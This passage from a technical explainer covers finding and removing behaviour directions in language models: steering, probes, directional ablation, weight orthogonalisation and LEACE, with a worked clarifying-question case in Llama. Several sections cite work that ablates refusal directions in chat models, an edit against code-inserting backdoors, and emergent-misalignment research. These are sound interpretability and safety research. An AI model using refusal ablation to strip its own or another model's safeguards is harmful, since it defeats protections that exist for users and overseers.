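Only the length differs. The shortcut saves researchers from choosing counterexamples, but it doesn't remove any other difference between the two kinds of example.

### Choosing the token position and the layer

Most researchers record the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Information flows only from earlier to later tokens, so no earlier position can draw on the whole request. Chat software usually adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) uses the last of these, so differences in the prompts' final words affect the state only through the context.

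The alternative is to average over the tokens of the answer, which *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls a common choice. But those tokens already contain the behaviour, so a direction computed from clarifying questions might partly represent question marks and phrases like "could you tell me", which result from the model's choice to ask.

*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) compared the last five token positions in its search for directions that control whether a model calls simple factual statements true. The final position gave the strongest effects, and the best layers were at 60–75% of the model's depth. The best layers may differ for other behaviours.

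One can choose a layer with little compute by testing how well each layer's mean difference classifies new examples. *DISCO* (2025) takes the midpoint between the two averages and counts how many held-out examples fall on the correct side of it. But this measures only how readable the behaviour is, and in a late layer a readable direction may be tied to particular output words.

The best layer for one answer format may be a poor choice for another. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) took a direction from models' yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer was correct, then added it while the models gave their verdicts as A or B. Halfway through the network, adding one unit of the direction raised the score of the letter meaning "correct", relative to the other letter, by 0.61 under one assignment of the letters and 0.49 under the reverse. At 75% of the depth,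 the figures were 1.30 and 0.46, and at 90% the effect under the reversed assignment was negative.

Jalal-Kamali used layer 40 of 80. It lies near the start of the range of layers where the behaviour was most readable, and it leaves half of the network to respond to a change. The direction is then

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀|

Dividing the direction vector by its length gives a unit vector r, so when researchers add αr to the state, α alone sets the size of the change.

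### When the prompts differ in more than the behaviour

The average state over a set of prompts reflects everything they have in common, including subject, length and tone. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that the difference in means isolates the behaviour only if these other components have similar averages in both sets. Even deliberately written pairs can fail this condition. To contrast formal and informal language, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a request for a professional email about quarterly results with a request to text a friend about them. The medium and recipient also differ, so the direction could partly represent email.

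In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage a difference in topic can do. They took ten concepts, sorted the instructions into five topics, and built two equal-sized sets of examples. One set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single topic. For each concept, they subtracted the average over all concepts from that concept's average, a variant of the difference in means.

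With the skewed set, the direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic, so the topic accounted for 72% of its squared length. Adding the direction also worked less well. A score combining expression of the concept, relevance and fluency fell from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale up to 2. Subtracting the topic component brought the score back up to 0.583. This fix requires knowing which topic to subtract, so an unnoticed difference would have stayed in the direction.

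The direction also depends on the prompt format. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat with seven types of prompt. Different types gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but these worked about equally well. A direction that works is therefore not necessarily the only one, and part of it may come from the format. Braun also found that adding a direction worked more reliably when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, which researchers can check before they intervene.

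### Other ways to estimate the direction

The difference in means treats the behaviour as the same shift for every prompt. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) argues against this because states often form clusters, for example by kind of request. If the behaviour shifts each cluster differently, the average shift may fit none of them well.

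*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists two methods closely related to the difference in means. One uses a single pair of prompts, so the result keeps all the peculiarities of that pair. The other computes the difference for many pairs and takes their first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. *DISCO* cites several studies in which the difference in means worked better than principal components or probe weights. But on a benchmark of many concepts, Xenos and colleagues found that a method based on principal components scored higher than the difference in means, with 0.49 against 0.41 in Qwen3-8B and 0.53 against 0.48 in Gemma 2 9B.

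A logistic probe learns one weight for each coordinate of the state, so that the weighted sum predicts whether the behaviour will occur. These weights form a direction. A ridge penalty discourages large weights, which helps when there are more coordinates than examples. If the two groups are far apart, the probe's direction is close to the mean difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines of 0.99 and 0.98 between the two directions for compassion in two models. For honesty they were 0.94 and 0.80, and the lower value came from the model in which honest and dishonest examples were harder to separate.

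Gradient methods start from the model's output instead of from labelled states. Yu and colleagues asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to factual statements and adjusted a vector step by step to reduce a loss with three parts:

loss = λ₁ × L_add + λ₂ × L_ablate + λ₃ × L_retain

L_add is low if adding the vector makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements. L_ablate is low if removing the vector's direction makes it answer "No" to true ones, and L_retain is low if responses to ordinary instructions stay the same. The λs set the weight of each term. In five models, ablating the direction found this way turned 98.6–100% of truthful answers into untruthful ones.

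Such a direction affects the output by design, but it may not represent what the researchers intended. A vector that promotes the word "Yes" over "No" would satisfy both L_add and L_ablate without representing truth. Reversing the meaning of the two words in some prompts would expose such a vector.

### Why the best separator can be a poor choice

A probe's weights have to detect the behaviour and cancel out whatever else varies in the same coordinates. Suppose a behaviour raises the first of two coordinates by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so the mean difference between examples with and without the behaviour is (2, 0). Both coordinates also rise and fall with the formality of the request, which is unrelated to the behaviour. Within each group, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8.

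The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). It subtracts most of the second coordinate, which cancels much of the formality in the first. If the states follow a normal distribution, a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it 99% of the time, compared with 92% for the mean difference. This percentage is called the AUROC, and chance is 50%.

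Suppose that the model uses only the first coordinate to choose its response. A push of length 1 along the classifier's direction changes that coordinate by only 0.78 and changes the irrelevant second coordinate by −0.62. The classifier's direction is also worse for ablation, because removing it from every state leaves the two averages 1.25 apart, while removing the mean difference makes them coincide.

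Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on real models with a family of directions that runs from one estimator to the other:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀), scaled to length 1

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together within each group. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. As λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. In the example above, λ = 0 gives the classifier's direction before scaling, (1, −0.8), while λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4) and λ = 10 gives (1, −0.07).

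Sadeghi and Becker used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment. The directions that separated best had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. To compare how well the directions changed the output, they set each one's strength so that all of them altered the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally. This prevented a direction from scoring better just because it disturbed the model more.

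For truthfulness, the direction that best separated the examples had 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, it worked about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had 27–56% more effect. When the texts used to find the direction matched those used to test it, that gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. So the mean difference is a sensible default for changing a behaviour, even when it is clearly worse at detecting that behaviour.

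The mean difference can still fail if the two sets contrast the wrong thing. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe distinguished the two kinds perfectly from the fifth layer on, yet the model often made up an answer. Adding the mean difference should have made the model decline more often, but it made the model fabricate more.

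The study is small, with 100 questions in this comparison, but the result has a plausible explanation. The two sets of questions differed in whether the place existed, but the researchers wanted to change how the model responded. Comparing questions about invented places that the model declined with ones that it answered would have targeted the behaviour more directly. Jalal-Kamali's labels, by contrast, record what the model did.

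### Testing the clarifying-question direction

Before changing anything in the model, Jalal-Kamali trained a logistic probe with a ridge penalty at every fourth layer to predict whether Llama would ask a question. The score was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each group, so guessing gives 0.5 even though the groups have 42 and 58 members. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866.

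With 8,192 coordinates and 100 examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly even if the labels are meaningless. Jalal-Kamali therefore scored the probe only on requests left out of training, and didn't use those requests to choose the penalty strength either. As a permutation test, Jalal-Kamali then repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. The accuracy with real labels passed this test from layer 4 on, and from layer 16 on it was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs. The 0.63 at layer 0 did not pass. The results in the later layers are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance or a flaw in the scoring.

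A permutation test can't show whether the probe detects something about the model's coming response or only about the request. Vague requests invite questions, and any competent model could represent vagueness. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe on the states of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that processed the same prompts but had not written the responses. This probe reached 0.72, so much of the signal comes from the requests, though the small model's states don't account for the remaining 14 points or so. The larger model may simply represent the same requests in more detail, so the control weakens the explanation that the probe detects only the request but doesn't rule it out.

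Jalal-Kamali used a steering test to check whether the direction can change the behaviour. He computed the mean difference at layer 40 from 50 requests, then added it at that layer, at every token position, while the model responded to the other 50. The state at layer 40 typically had a length of 12.1, so the longest vector added was about as long as the state.

| Strength of the push | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
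|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions (%) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 86 |

The rate rises at every step. The reported p-values also imply that every response that changed category at −12 or +12 changed as expected. The direction came from other requests, so it can't have worked merely by fitting the test requests.

The zero-strength run also matters because a commercial host running its own version of the model produced the original responses, while the recorded states came from the published weights. In this unmodified local run, 48 of the 50 responses had the same label as the hosted ones, so the labels and the states do describe the same behaviour. The higher derail rate also doesn't seem to come from broken text, which could count as "derail" because the label includes off-task replies. Jalal-Kamali found the text fluent at both extremes, and the derails at +12 were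 requests for clarification containing several questions.

Jalal-Kamali reports no random-direction control for this test. One with a push of the same size would be useful, although a general disturbance would be unlikely to eliminate the questions when the push has one sign and double them when it has the other. A direction computed from shuffled labels is a stricter control because it reflects how the states actually vary. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, such directions changed the score by at most 0.005 per unit of push, compared with 0.46 to 2.39 for the real direction.

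Steering along the direction can produce or prevent clarifying questions, but only removing the direction tests whether the model normally relies on it. Removing it cut the rate of clarifying questions by more than half.

The last check is whether the direction depends on the particular requests in the sample. Jalal-Kamali computed the mean-difference direction separately from each half of the data, and the two versions had a cosine of 0.82. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. The ridge estimates from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29, even though they separated held-out requests about as well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 compared with 0.89 and 0.96 for the mean difference. When there are far more coordinates than examples, many directions separate the groups, and changing a few requests can change which one the ridge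 estimate selects.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the cosine to expect between mean differences from two halves of a data set:

expected cosine = 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of examples per group in the full set, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the true averages divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate. The formula assumes groups of equal size, which is roughly true here. A cosine of 0.82 corresponds to a κ of about 18. Doubling the number of requests would double κ and raise the expected cosine to 0.90.

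Under the same assumptions, each half's direction has a cosine of about √0.82, or 0.91, with the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give, so sampling noise is modest. However, a bias common to both halves would not lower the cosine between their directions. If vague requests are more common among the clarifying questions in each half, both directions contain vagueness and agree partly for that reason.

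## Removing the direction from activations or weights

Steering adds the same vector to every state. Removing a direction means subtracting a different amount each time, because some states extend far along it and others hardly at all. Let r be a unit vector, such as the clarifying-question direction, and x the residual stream at one token position. We need the number c that leaves x' = x − cr with no component along r:

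r·x' = r·x − c(r·r) = 0

Since r has length one, r·r = 1 and c = r·x. Directional ablation therefore replaces x with

x' = x − (r·x)r

If r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (2, 1, 3), the component of x along r is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the ablation subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The dot product of x' with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so x' has no component along r. The third coordinate stays at 3 because r's third coordinate is 0. A second ablation would change nothing, and no smaller change to x would bring its component along r to zero.

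The formula works only for a vector of length one. The vector (1.2, 1.6, 0) points the same way as r but has length 2, and using it in the formula gives (−2.8, −5.4, 3). The component along r is then −6 instead of 0, which is a strong push in the opposite direction.

### Why the ablation runs at every layer and position

A single ablation halfway up the network is not enough, because the blocks above it keep adding to the stream. If the next block adds (0.5, 0.5, 0) to x', the component along r returns to 0.7. A block can restore the component whenever the rest of the state still contains the information the model computed it from, such as how vague a request is. Jalal-Kamali gives this as the reason for removing the layer-40 direction at all 80 layers of Llama.

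Yu and colleagues ablate twice in each layer, once before the attention block and once between the attention block and the feed-forward block. The second ablation removes whatever the attention block has just written along r before the feed-forward block reads it.

The ablation also has to cover every token position, including each new token the model generates. Otherwise, attention blocks could carry a component left at an early token to the position where the model chooses its answer.

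### Writing the ablation into the weights

Hooks can perform all these subtractions while the model runs, but they have to accompany the model wherever someone uses it. Weight orthogonalisation makes the change permanent. A block's last step is to multiply its internal activations z by an output matrix W and add the result, Wz, to the stream. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) derives the edit in one line, by applying the ablation to what the block writes:

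Wz − r(rᵀWz) = (W − r(rᵀW))z

So a block with the matrix

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

writes exactly what the original block would have written, minus the part along r. The formula treats each column of W like a state. A column w becomes w − (r·w)r. With the same r as before, the column (1, 0, 2) has r·w = 0.6, so the edit subtracts (0.36, 0.48, 0) and leaves (0.64, −0.48, 2).

If every matrix that writes to the stream gets this treatment, the edited model behaves like the original model with hooks. One can show this by following both models up the network:

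1. The embedding matrix supplies the first state at each position. In one model a hook removes that state's component along r, and in the other the embedding never contained it, so both start from the same state.
2. Suppose that both models have the same state x before some block, with no component along r. The block reads the same input in both, so it computes the same z.
3. The hooked model adds Wz and then ablates the sum. Since x has nothing left to remove, the result is x + W'z. The edited model adds W'z directly and arrives at the same state.
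4. The third step applies to every block up to the top, so both models give the same scores for every token, apart from rounding.

The argument fails if the edit misses anything that writes to the stream. Each layer writes to it twice, once from attention and once from the feed-forward block (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*). The embedding also writes to the stream, and some older models, such as GPT-2, add a vector for each token's position. In mixture-of-experts models, which have several alternative feed-forward blocks per layer, each block has its own output matrix.

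### Biases, missed matrices and partial edits

Many blocks also add a constant vector b, called a bias, so their output is Wz + b. The bias needs the same edit, b' = b − (r·b)r. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) works through the same algebra for centring, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each of them. Centring ablates the direction whose coordinates are all equal, and folding it into a model likewise requires changing both the output matrix and the bias.

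If someone edits W but forgets the bias (0, 1, 0), the block adds 0.8 along r at every position, whatever the text. Later blocks receive this constant as input, and the constants from many layers can add up, so the edited model no longer matches the hooked one.

Missing a matrix is more serious because its contribution depends on the input. If the embedding stays unchanged, for example, each token keeps its original component along r throughout the network, and every later block can read it.

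Some researchers deliberately edit only part of the network. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) removes several directions associated with toxic language, but only from the feed-forward output matrices. Kim and colleagues use a modified form of the edit against backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave as an attacker has chosen. They change the attention and feed-forward output matrices in layers 12 to 34, using a separate direction for each layer. After this edit, layer 20, for example, no longer writes along its own direction, but the stream can still contain what earlier layers wrote along it. The edit lowered the success rate of one kind of attack, which inserts malicious code, to 0%. This differs from removing one direction everywhere, so results for one method may not hold for the other.

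The equivalence also depends on the model's design. Kim and colleagues assume that the feed-forward block's output goes directly into the stream. Some models, such as Gemma 2, first normalise the output and multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. If the factor is 2 for the second coordinate and 1 for the others, the edited column (0.64, −0.48, 2) becomes (0.64, −0.96, 2), which has a component of −0.38 along r. Hooks that act on the stream itself avoid this problem.

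*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* also describes a partial edit, W − a·r(rᵀW), which for a between 0 and 1 weakens a behaviour instead of removing it. Only the full edit, with a = 1, is equivalent to ablating at every layer. With a = 0.5, the edited embedding contributes half of its original component along r, and that half stays in the stream, whereas a hook that halves the component at every layer would leave only a quarter after two applications.

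### Masking a neuron and ablating a direction

The columns of a feed-forward block's output matrix are the output vectors of its neurons. If neuron j has activation s and output vector w_j, its contribution along r is

s × (r·w_j)

This number links the two techniques. A very active neuron contributes nothing along r if its output vector is perpendicular to r. Suppose neuron j has the output vector (1, 0, 2) from above and an activation of 3.

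| | Neuron's addition to the stream | Component along r |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | (3, 0, 6) | 1.8 |
| Neuron masked with zero | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Direction ablated | (1.92, −1.44, 6) | 0 |

Masking deletes everything the neuron writes, including its contribution to other concepts, but all other neurons and attention heads can still write along r. Directional ablation deletes only the part along r, which in this example leaves 93% of the output vector's squared length. It deletes that part from everything that writes to the stream, so it is better suited to a behaviour that many neurons produce together. Masking is better suited to testing whether a particular group of neurons matters.

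The table assumes that the neuron's activation stays at 3, but directional ablation also changes neurons' inputs. A neuron with input weights (1, 1, 0) gets a dot product of 3 from the original state (2, 1, 3) but only 0.2 from the ablated state (0.8, −0.6, 3). Its activation may therefore fall sharply, which would also shrink its output in other directions. Only neurons whose input weights are perpendicular to r are certain to get the same dot product from the original and ablated states.

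*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) measures how much each neuron's contribution along a direction from a toxicity probe changes after training meant to make a model less toxic. A neuron's contribution is its average activation times the component of its output vector along that direction. Adding up contributions along the clarifying-question direction separately for the Spanish, code and shared neurons from a domain profile would indicate which groups write that direction.

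### What ablation guarantees

Directional ablation grew out of concept erasure, in which researchers try to make an attribute, such as a person's gender, impossible to predict from a vector. One aim was to stop classifiers from using the attribute. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction of the classifier's weights from the vectors, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. One round is rarely enough because several directions can each carry part of the attribute, as in the earlier example of a behaviour mixed with formality.

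*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested a single projection along the difference in means instead. This projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the relations between other words less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection is enough. At the layer and position where the researchers computed r, the difference in means, μ₁ − μ₀, lies entirely along r. Ablation is linear and removes everything along r, so it removes this difference and makes the two means equal.

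Both classes have the same average state, so a linear predictor does no better than a constant guess under any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the cross-entropy used to train logistic probes. A linear predictor computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so its average output over a class equals its output for the average state, which is the same for both classes. With a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is at least as high as the loss of their average, so giving that same output every time would do at least as well.

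For the clarifying-question data, the best constant guess is a probability of 42% for every request, which has a loss of 0.68 nats. After ablation at layer 40, no linear probe could achieve a lower loss on the examples used to compute the averages. *LEACE* also proves the converse for cross-entropy, that if no linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant guess, the averages must be equal.

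### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns convex losses, and accuracy is not one. Suppose some weighted sum of the coordinates is 0 for every request that the model answers. For requests that lead to a question, it is 1 in three cases out of four and −3 in the fourth. Both averages are 0, so training with cross-entropy would give this sum a weight of zero. Yet a rule that predicts a question whenever the sum exceeds 0.5 would be right about all of the answered requests and three-quarters of the others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the corresponding point about AUROC, which can stay above chance when the averages are equal. (It would be 75% in this example.)

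Non-linear traces of the behaviour can survive too. Suppose one coordinate is 2 or −2, equally often, when the behaviour is about to occur, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0 in both cases, but its absolute value reveals the behaviour perfectly. Two ReLU neurons, one for positive and one for negative values, can compute that absolute value. Since feed-forward blocks consist of non-linear neurons, the model may still be able to use information that no linear probe can find. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide an attribute from every non-linear predictor without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

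Because r is estimated from a sample, ablating it makes the averages coincide exactly only on the examples used to compute it. If, as estimated earlier, each half's clarifying-question direction has a cosine of about 0.91 with the direction from unlimited data, ablating that half's direction would still leave about 42% of the true distance between the averages, in directions perpendicular to the one removed.

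The guarantee does not apply to other layers, where the difference between the averages may point in another direction. For example, if that difference has a cosine of 0.5 with r at layer 60, ablating r there leaves 87% of its length. Even at layer 40, the guarantee strictly holds only if the model is unchanged up to that point. When hooks also ablate r in layers 1 to 39, the states that reach layer 40 differ from those Jalal-Kamali used to compute r. They have no component along r, but their averages may now differ along another direction.

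*LEACE* solves this problem with a procedure called concept scrubbing. It computes an edit for the first layer, applies it, passes the edited states to the next layer, and repeats the process through the last layer. This removes the linear traces at every layer, which a single direction cannot guarantee, but it requires a separate edit for each layer.

*LEACE* also shows that an orthogonal projection, such as directional ablation, is usually not the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. In the formality example, with both coordinates measured from their overall averages, directional ablation sets the first coordinate to zero, while the LEACE edit replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second, which is 0.8 times the second. With groups of equal size, the mean squared change is 1.36 for LEACE and 2 for directional ablation, because the LEACE edit keeps some of the information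 about formality.

When the researchers removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. If they had used only the orthogonal projection, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. Directional ablation removes just one dimension, so the excess harm may be smaller, but it could still lead to an overestimate.

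*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) applied this kind of linear erasure to refusal in chat models and showed that one can perform it on either the activations or the weights.

### Ablating the clarifying-question direction

To test whether Llama normally relies on the direction, Jalal-Kamali ablated it while the model responded to 50 requests that were not used to compute it. He then swapped the two halves of the data and repeated the test, so that each of the 100 requests was tested once. The table gives the number of responses labelled as clarifying questions.

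| | First 50 requests | Other 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 21 | 23 |
| Direction ablated | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction ablated | 19 | 23 |

Over both halves, the number of clarifying questions fell from 44 to 14, compared with 42 under the random direction. In the first half, 14 responses stopped being clarifying questions and 2 became clarifying questions (p = 0.004). In the second half, 18 stopped being clarifying questions and none became one. Under the random direction, 4 labels changed in the first half and none in the second.

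The random ablation changed the wording of 42 responses in the first half and 44 in the second, but it is a weak control because it removes very little. In 8,192 dimensions, a state of length 12.1 typically has a component of only about 0.13 along a random direction. Its component along the clarifying-question direction is probably larger. A stricter control would ablate an unrelated direction along which the states have an equally large component. Even without that control, a general disturbance would not obviously make the model ask fewer questions.

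The test therefore supports the claim that Llama needs this direction to produce most of its clarifying questions on requests of this kind. Jalal-Kamali draws the same conclusion and notes that the direction does not account for all of them. The 14 remaining questions could come from error in the estimated direction, other directions or non-linear traces, and the experiment does not distinguish between these.

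### Sentiment and misalignment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, had already used the term "directional ablation" for an experiment on film reviews. They took sentences that contained a comma and that the model Pythia-2.8B correctly classified as positive or negative, then ablated sentiment directions at every layer and token. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%, and the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers shrank by 71%. Ablating random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

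Ablating the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model apparently stores a phrase's sentiment at the comma that follows it and uses it later. An ablation limited to emotional words such as "terrible" could miss this. But the gap between the scores shrank by only 18%, a quarter of the full effect, so the share of the effect that passes through commas depends on the measure. Replacing the whole state at each comma with an average comma state did about as much harm as removing only the sentiment direction. This suggests that the direction contains most of what the model uses from the commas in this task.

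Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied the projection during training. Further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf first looked for directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. He ran the same response through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, each time after a different description of the speaker, and compared the model's internal states. Since the response was identical, any differences had to come from the descriptions. He kept four directions in each of four subject areas, and the sets for different areas overlapped far more than random ones would.

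When Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker directions from the residual stream throughout training, 0.0% of the trained model's answers were broadly misaligned, compared with 27.7% when nothing was removed. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. But the model trained without the reckless-speaker directions also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so removing them may have prevented the training from taking effect at all, rather than only blocking its spread to other topics.

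Applying the same projection to the weight updates instead of the stream had no effect (26.6% compared with 26.7%), possibly because this restricts only the changes made in training, and the existing weights can still write along the removed directions. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, but none removed the misalignment.

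## When the edit misses the behaviour or breaks the text

Like Nadaf's weight edits, an ablation can leave a behaviour in place. It can also break the text. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, describe both failures for refusal directions across eight chat models. In some models the edit had little effect, while Gemma-2-9B began answers with "Here's the truth:" and then repeated the word "Here". In milder failures, the edited model writes fluently but answers ordinary requests differently than before.

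### When nothing changes

If a behaviour survives ablation, the edit may have missed something that writes to the residual stream. Researchers can check for this by measuring the residual stream's component along the ablated direction at every layer while the edited model generates text.

*The Pain Axis* (2026) included this check. The researchers had found a direction that made models express distress when added to the stream. They removed it from every matrix that writes to the stream, and also tried removing it with hooks at all layers, at one layer and at bands of layers. Finally, they removed several related directions at once. In 24 of 25 models, the responses to unpleasant scenarios stayed essentially the same.

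So the direction can produce expressions of distress, but the models' usual responses don't depend on it. If the intact models rarely expressed distress in these scenarios, the ablation had little to remove. The researchers therefore conclude only that the edit does not change this baseline. In Jalal-Kamali's test, by contrast, the intact model asked clarifying questions often enough for a drop to be easy to see.

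### Zero is not a neutral value

Suppose ordinary states average 5 along r and states with the behaviour average 9. Directional ablation sets the component to 0 in both cases, so the later layers may receive unfamiliar input. Setting it to 5 instead avoids this problem.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, introduced this correction. They argue that zero has no special meaning as a default, because typical states often lie far from the origin and because the typical level of most behaviours is not "none". Their edit adds back the component of the ordinary average μ₀:

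x' = x − (r·x)r + (r·μ₀)r

Plain ablation and this version remove the same information, because both set every state's component along r to the same constant. They differ only in the value of that constant, much as setting a neuron's activation to zero differs from setting it to its mean.

The full method can also set the behaviour to a chosen level by adding α(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ is the average state with the behaviour. In the example, α = 0 gives a component of 5 and α = 1 gives 9. In practice, values slightly outside this range worked best (−0.5 and 1.5 for Llama 3 8B), so the two averages do not correspond exactly to "off" and "on".

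The clearest case for the correction is Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. After plain ablation it answered a request with a jumble of digits, symbols and word fragments, but with the correction it wrote coherent sentences. Marshall and colleagues found that plain ablation changed the model's states much more than it changed Llama 2's. One printed example from one model shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

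Sometimes most of the damage comes from editing a single token position. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) tests a direction through which a model's earlier yes-or-no answers influence its later ones. Ablating it at every position made some of the 19 models much worse at predicting ordinary text, mostly because of the edit to the first token. When the researchers left that token unedited, perplexity in Gemma-2-27B was only about 10% above normal. When they instead left every position with an unusually large state unedited, it was 2.61 times normal.

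The damage tended to be greater in models where the ablated direction was closer to the one along which ordinary text varies most (a rank correlation of 0.73). Neither the size of the first token's state nor the distance the ablation moved it predicted the damage. The paper locates the damage at the first token but does not explain why that token is so sensitive.

### What ablation does after the last layer

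Dang and Ngo worked out exactly how ablation changes a model's choice of words if it takes place after the last layer. At that point only two steps remain. The model rescales the state to a standard length, multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor, and then the unembedding matrix turns it into vocabulary scores. Both the learned factors and the unembedding are linear, so subtracting a multiple of r from the state subtracts a multiple of a fixed list of numbers from the scores:

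new scores = k × (old scores − √d × cos(x, r) × f)

Here d is the number of dimensions and f is the list of scores that r itself would produce, which Dang and Ngo call r's footprint. The cosine between the state and r determines how strongly the edit acts. The positive number k comes from the rescaling and doesn't change which token scores highest.

Suppose a model has 3,600 dimensions, so √d is 60, and it gives "Could" a score of 20 and "Here" a score of 18. The footprint is 1 for "Could" and −0.5 for "Here".

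| Cosine | New score for "Could" | New score for "Here" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 19.5 |
| 0.40 | −4 | 30 |

At a cosine of 0.05, the edit replaces the start of a clarifying question with the start of an answer. At 0.40, the tokens that the footprint promotes replace almost everything the model would otherwise have written. If this happens at every step, the model repeats the same few tokens.

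Dang and Ngo used the formula to predict the first token of each edited answer and were right 96.1% of the time. The rate was at least 96.3% in seven models but only 82.1% in Gemma-2-9B. They attribute the exception to what Gemma writes later in its answers, but that cannot explain a different first token.

The collapse index compares the size of this change with the differences between the model's own scores:

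collapse index = s × √d × |cos(x, r)| × σ_f / σ_scores

The σs are standard deviations over the vocabulary, and s is the strength of the edit, where s = 1 is a full ablation. At values well below 1, the edit reorders only tokens with similar scores. At values around 1, the footprint begins to outweigh what the model has computed from the text.

Of the 144 combinations of model, type of edit and sample of prompts tested, six had an average index above 1. All six were plain ablations of Gemma-2-9B, and about 50% of their outputs collapsed, compared with an average of 0.6% for the other 138. But only this model crossed the threshold of 1, and the transition is gradual. At three-quarters strength, Gemma's index was about 0.77, yet 20% of its outputs collapsed. An average below 1 can include individual states with a much higher index.

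### Overlap with ordinary states

A cosine is an angle measured from the origin, and the states after the last layer lie far from it, clustered around a common direction. Let m be a unit vector that points towards the average ordinary state, after rescaling all states to the same length. Then

overlap = |r·m|

If the overlap is zero, ordinary states have an average cosine of about zero with r, and the edit changes most of them only slightly. With a large overlap, the edit acts on nearly all text. In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap was 0.44 and the average cosine for ordinary prompts was −0.28.

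Overlap can also make an edit too weak. If the common direction contributes −3 along r to every state and the behaviour adds 4, states with the behaviour have a component of 1 along r and ordinary states have −3. Ablation sets both to zero, so it moves ordinary states three times as far as the states it is meant to change.

Dang and Ngo's centred ablation removes the overlap from the direction before using it:

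r_c = (r − (r·m)m) / |r − (r·m)m|

A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from the offset that Marshall and colleagues add. Let the ordinary average be (10, 0), so m is (1, 0), and let r be (0.5, 0.87). The overlap is 0.5 and the centred direction is (0, 1). The averages along r are 5 and 9, as before.

| Edit | Ordinary average | Average with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0) | (12, 3.5) |
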